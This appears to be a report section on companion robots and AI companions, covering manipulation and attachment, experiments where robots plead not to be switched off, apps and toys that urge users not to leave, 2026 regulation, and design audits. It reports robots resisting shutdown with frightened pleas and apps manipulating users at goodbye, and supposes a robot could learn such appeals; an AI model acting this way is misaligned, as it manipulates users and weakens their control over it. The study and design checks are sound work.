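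*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)*, another version of the entry from Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, describes a quiet Lovot and an active one. The quiet Lovot has its sound switched off and only purrs and blinks when someone touches it. The active one approaches people, follows them, and responds to sounds with noises and tilts of the head. If the active Lovot reduced loneliness more, the cause could be its initiative, its voice, or its movement. The trial also has no Lovot that approaches people at replayed or random times, so even if it showed that initiative helps, it would not show that needs do.

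The registration gives no results, and the team may never have run this comparison. A later version on Syfrah has the same registration number but describes 100 people at a community centre in Fuzhou. It compares a Lovot that people personalise in a "co-design ceremony" with an identical one that they don't personalise. Tundra Space's *The Impact of Socially Supportive Robotic Intervention on Loneliness* lists 90 people for this design and includes follow-ups one and three months after the sessions end. These would help to show whether any benefit lasts, but both robots in this version behave as Lovots normally do.

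The Shanghai version would also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group. If its 60 participants were split equally, each group would have 20, enough for a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. In the invented example at the start of this section, the needs reduced loneliness by 1 point. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, that is a difference of 0.2, and the trial needs 400 people per group.

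A researcher needs far fewer people if each person lives with both versions of the robot, because each person's scores can then be compared with their own. If a person's loneliness scores in the two periods have a correlation of 0.7, about 120 people are enough, compared with 800 in two separate groups. Half should start with the robot that has needs and half with the one that replays its timing. The researcher can switch the software overnight without telling the owner which version is running, and the robot will still look and sound the same in the morning.

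## Preventing manipulation and unhealthy attachment

Suppose a home robot approaches its owner one evening and asks for half an hour of company, but she says she wants to finish her book. If the robot says "All right" and leaves, it has interrupted her for only a few seconds. If it lowers its head and stays beside her chair, she may well put the book down, and the robot's record will look the same as if she had wanted to talk.

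When a robot displays a need, people may feel that they ought to do something about it, even if they know it is a machine. In an experiment in *Believing in BERT* (2016), a robot dropped an egg, showed distress, and later asked participants whether it had got the job. At least nine of them seemed at a loss and tried to soften their answer, although the set-up didn't allow this. *Believing in BERT* suggests that they hesitated to say no because they expected the robot to show distress again.

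Refusing or harming a robot can also cause guilt. Several of the women who scolded Kismet felt guilty when it looked sad. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) cites an experiment in which people felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an object that didn't respond to them.

People who pick up litter for Okada's Trash Box feel this pull too and often enjoy helping, so it is not bad in itself. It becomes manipulation when a design uses it to override a decision the person has already made, such as to go on reading or to switch the robot off. Someone can be very fond of a robot in a healthy way, but the attachment becomes unhealthy when it keeps taking away things they value more, such as sleep, money or time with other people.

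### What a company gains from a needy robot

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. A company that earned money from a robot in the same way could make the robot's need for social contact grow faster, so that it would ask for contact more often.

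Suppose an owner wants two half-hour conversations a day and refuses all other approaches, and that each refusal lowers the robot's deficit to 0.20.

| Growth per hour | Approaches in 14 hours | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Doubling the growth rate triples the number of times she has to say no. If she finds that unpleasant, she will probably start saying yes more often, and the company will get its extra minutes without changing what the robot says.

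A company can make its robot lonelier without anyone planning it. If a team tests two rates at which the robot's loneliness grows, each in a thousand homes, and keeps the one that produces more minutes of use, it will probably keep the higher rate. The owner is unlikely to suspect the company, because the robot will seem to have become lonelier on its own.

A flat monthly fee, like the one Panasonic charges for Nicobo, gives a company less reason to lengthen each conversation. But it gives the company a reason to make owners reluctant to cancel, and a robot that protests when someone leaves it or turns it off could have that effect.

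### Objecting to the off switch

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested whether such a protest works. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with the others. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled it.

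A voice from a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot called out "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on. Of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent, only one left it on.

That is strong evidence that the protest had an effect, though the size of that effect is uncertain. With 43 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who gave in is about 19% to 45%.

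The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two wondered whether they could keep interacting with it, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and the protest surprised one.

Those who did switch the robot off took longer if it had protested, especially if it had been businesslike until then:

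| Earlier conversation | Robot protested | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate more with the friendly robot. They suggest that the businesslike robot's outburst clashed with people's impression of it, so people needed time to make sense of the outburst. Friendliness did not significantly change how many people left the robot on. But people liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stressed afterwards. The effect was small, but it suggests that turning off a likeable robot can be harder on its owner.

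The participants had little reason to switch the robot off, since leaving it on had no disadvantage for them. On average, they rated the loudspeaker message about halfway between a request and a free choice. An owner who wants to sleep has a much better reason to switch a robot off.

For *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students in Hungary beforehand to turn off a Nao robot at the end of a task. When the students went to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five of them left it on at that point, saying either that they didn't want to turn it off or that they didn't know what to do. They turned it off after the experimenter assured them that doing so was safe and wouldn't harm the robot.

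Whether the student had supervised the robot or worked with it as an equal made no significant difference to the decision. People who had more positive attitudes to robots or felt tense about the request were more likely to leave the robot on. Every robot in this study protested, so we can't tell how many students would have hesitated with a silent one. The study still supports Horstmann and colleagues' result, because about a third of people again gave way, this time despite a clear instruction to turn the robot off.

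Őrsi and colleagues also describe two related studies. In 2007, Bartneck and co-workers told people that turning off a robot would erase its memories and personality. Everyone turned it off, but they hesitated almost three times as long if it had been intelligent and agreeable. In 2019, Spatola had a robot protest while a person asked the participant to turn it off. People who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to turn it off. None of these experiments involved owners who had lived with a robot for months, so the effect at home could be stronger because owners are attached to the robot, or weaker because they are used to its protests.

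Switching off a robot can be unpleasant even if it doesn't speak. Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robot arm seemed to watch, then to turn the arm off. For half of them, all the motors stopped at once and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 described the movement in negative terms, such as "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up before the motors stopped, and 17 of 20 described this in neutral terms, such as going to sleep.

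### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied appeals that come just after someone says they are leaving. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 chats, 200 with each of six companion apps. After four exchanges the model said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of chats, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did, which shows that an AI companion doesn't have to. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated social purpose.

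The researchers then tested the appeals on 1,161 adults in the United States. Each person chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The bot gave one of six replies, and the person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing either one of these appeals or a neutral reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

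| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |

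People stayed longer after each of the five appeals than after the neutral reply. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear "one more thing". Anger led people to send more messages, some of them to tell the bot off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed.

Guilt had no effect in this experiment, which complicates the idea that needy robots work by making people feel guilty. "I need you" was the weakest way to hold people, and it annoyed them. However, De Freitas and colleagues hadn't expected much guilt after a single chat with a stranger. They also read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 43% of people had replied courteously (one told a pleading bot, "You take care of yourself too") and 75% had said again that they wanted to leave.

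The appeal to curiosity is the most worrying of the five. It held people about six times as long as a neutral goodbye without making them more likely to say they would quit. In a further experiment, it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, and people who stayed for it didn't expect to enjoy the conversation any more than people who got a neutral reply. So although customers may punish a company for a clingy companion, they are unlikely to do so when the companion uses curiosity to keep them talking.

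### AI toys

The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) found similar behaviour in toys when it tested four with built-in chatbots for its 2025 toy safety report. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, the robot Miko 3 and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI, sold for children between 3 and 12. According to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), two of the toys "at times discouraged us from leaving" when testers said they had to go.

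Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) reviewed the toys Miko 3, Grem and Bondu and rated their risk "unacceptable". Its objections included design features that create emotional attachment. The children's advocacy group Fairplay had already advised parents not to buy AI toys, with the support of more than 150 experts and organisations. In a statement reported by Michigan Public (2025), Fairplay programme director Rachel Franz named "false trust and friendship" among the harms.

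In response, the toy maker Curio told NewsNation that it had carefully designed its guardrails and that parents can monitor conversations (*Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*). A parent reading a transcript would easily notice a sexual remark but might overlook "Don't go yet", because it sounds like something a friend would say.

PIRG's testers played the child themselves, so these tests show what the toys can do but not how long real children would stay or how they would feel. A four-year-old is less likely than an adult to see through the appeal, but no experiment like De Freitas and colleagues' has measured how large the difference is.

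### From apps to robots

A talking robot can time its appeals the same way, because it can recognise a goodbye as easily as an app can and use the same language model that produces "before you go" on a phone. A robot can also react when someone stands up or walks to the door. That would give it more chances to appeal, because people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of the chats in De Freitas and colleagues' data.

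The finding about guilt may not carry over to robots. The app users had known the bot for 15 minutes and would never meet it again, while an owner sees her robot every day. Some of Horstmann and colleagues' participants felt sorry for a robot after only 10 minutes, which suggests that a body and a frightened voice can matter even in a short meeting. Nobody has compared the same appeals in an app and a robot.

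The threat of losing customers may also be weaker for robot makers than for app makers. People can delete an app in seconds, but an owner who has paid hundreds of pounds for a robot and grown fond of it has more to lose by giving it up.

A robot with a need for company could also discover these appeals by itself. The home robot's deficit falls by 0.01 for every minute of conversation. In the experiment, the appeal to curiosity added 82 seconds of conversation compared with a neutral reply, which would lower the deficit by about 0.014. This reward is small, but a robot that learns from changes in its deficit would repeat the appeal.

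Growth rates deserve at least as much attention as farewells. Gaining 82 seconds at each of four goodbyes a day would give the robot less than six extra minutes. With the owner who wants two conversations a day, doubling the growth rate from 0.10 to 0.20 an hour makes the robot ask four more times, for half an hour each, or two hours in all.

### One-sided bonds and deception

Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, argues in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2012) that people become attached to robots that can't feel anything for them in return, and that companies could exploit this attachment, for example by having a robot persuade its owner to buy a product. *Critical Perspectives in Human–Robot Interaction Design* mentions a similar argument by van Wynsberghe, who wants robots to support reciprocity between people instead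 of offering a fake version of it.

The usual reply is that one-sided attachments are common and mostly harmless. People love characters in novels and name their cars, knowing that the love isn't returned. This is a good answer to the claim that such a bond is bad in itself, but it doesn't answer Scheutz's worry about companies. Unlike a novel, a robot can be built to detect when someone is about to stop using it and ask them to stay longer.

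*Granny and the Robots* (2012), by Amanda and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, lists deception, infantilisation and loss of human contact among the risks of using robots to care for older people. In later work, the Sharkeys argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, so what matters is whether the false impression does harm.

A robot's display of need can put pressure on people even when they know that it is a machine. The students in the switch-off experiments knew that they were dealing with a robot, and about a third of them still gave way to its plea. Owners can therefore be manipulated even if they are right that they aren't deceived. Most adults know that a robot is a machine, but young children and people with advanced dementia often don't, so a display of need may also deceive them.

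In 2010, experts convened by two UK research councils drew up the British principles of robotics. One principle is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent. According to the commentary, a robot pet can give people pleasure and comfort, but once someone is attached to it, a manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs that cost the owner more money.

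Another defence of needy robots is that looking after something weak can be good for people. The children who cared for Robin practised managing diabetes, and some Nicobo owners enjoy guessing what their robot wants. The idea is reasonable, though there is still little evidence of lasting benefits. But it doesn't justify designing robots to make refusal painful. A child can learn from treating Robin's low blood glucose, and be proud of it, even if the robot doesn't cry when she goes home.

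### The law in late 2026

**European Union.** Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely.

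The Act can cover a physical robot, because its definition of an AI system includes machines whose outputs influence physical environments. The European Parliament's summary gives voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children as an example of a banned system. But the recitals, which explain how to read the Act, exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore covers a robot that uses a language model to generate its pleas, but may not cover one that pleads according to a hand-written formula.

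The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. A robot is unlikely to cause such harm by keeping an adult in an interaction for another minute and a half, but it might if it led a lonely person to give up sleep or spend their savings.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services offered to the public that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). For minors, the services must not generate content that could trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits (Xinhua in the Macau Post Daily, 2026, *China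 regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*).

This scope is defined by what a service does, with no mention of whether it has a body, so a talking companion robot would seem to fall within it. According to AI Spectrum India's *China releases draft rules for AI-powered human-like interaction services*, the draft referred to both products and services and listed text, images, audio and video as ways of engaging users. It is less clear whether the rules cover a robot like Lovot, which expresses itself through movement, touch and wordless sounds.

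California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems with a natural-language interface that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. If users could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must tell them that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must by default remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours.

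The definition makes no exception for robots. It exempts smart speakers, but only those that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, which implies that a device that does both is covered. A robot that can't converse in words falls outside the law. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take steps to avoid encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement, so the law doesn't ban appeals to stay when a user says goodbye.

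| Rule | Talking robot | Robot without language | Appeal to an adult who says goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Covered if it is an AI system under the Act | The same | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
| China's interim measures | Probably covered | Unclear | Users must have a convenient way to leave |
| California's SB 243 | Covered if it can sustain a relationship | Not covered | Not banned |

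None of the three rules restricts how fast a robot's need for company may grow. A manufacturer can therefore obey all of them and still sell a robot that its owner has to refuse six times a day.

### Design checks

A team can run De Freitas and colleagues' audit on its own robot by saying goodbye to it 200 times, in different words and after conversations of different lengths. People who didn't write the software should judge the replies. A reply passes if it is short and contains no question, no hint that the robot has more to tell and nothing about how the robot will feel. If all 200 pass, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. At four goodbyes a day, a 1.5% rate would mean about one failure every 17 days. The team should repeat the audit after each update, because a new language model can change the replies even if the robot's needs stay the same.

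The audit should include movement, so a robot that says "Good night" and then follows its owner to the bedroom door should fail. If the robot learns by being rewarded for reducing its deficit, its designer should also exclude any reduction that occurs after the person has said goodbye, so that the robot gains nothing by delaying them.

The off switch should work at once, without the robot pleading or making a sad face. If the robot can do so safely, it should then fold itself up slowly instead of collapsing. However, Oberlender and Erel's participants rated the robotic arm that folded as more likeable and more animate, which could make some owners more reluctant to turn a robot off. The team can check this by timing how long owners take to turn it off. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people took four to five seconds on average to turn off a robot that stayed silent, so an average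 of 15 seconds would be a reason to tone down the robot's behaviour.

To find out whether a robot's display of need pressures people, the team can ask them later the same day whether they had wanted each conversation they accepted. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 approaches from a robot that looks sad when refused and 55 of 100 from one that keeps a neutral expression, but say they wanted only 50 of the conversations with each. The sad expression then led to 25 more unwanted conversations, which a company that measured only minutes of use would count as a success.

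The owner should be able to see and lower the growth rate, and an update should never raise it without her permission. Robots for young children or people with dementia need stricter settings, because these users may not understand that they can refuse. Such a robot can ask for a hug, but it shouldn't show distress if it doesn't get one, and a carer should be able to switch off these requests.

Finally, the company has to plan for when the robot stops working. Oberlender and Erel cite interviews in which owners described repairs as "treatment" and "hospitalization", and note that some companies already offer funerals for robots they can't repair. A company that encourages this kind of attachment should tell buyers how long it will provide repairs and online services. It should also let them keep a copy of what the robot has learned, so that they don't have to keep paying a monthly fee to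 preserve its memory of them.
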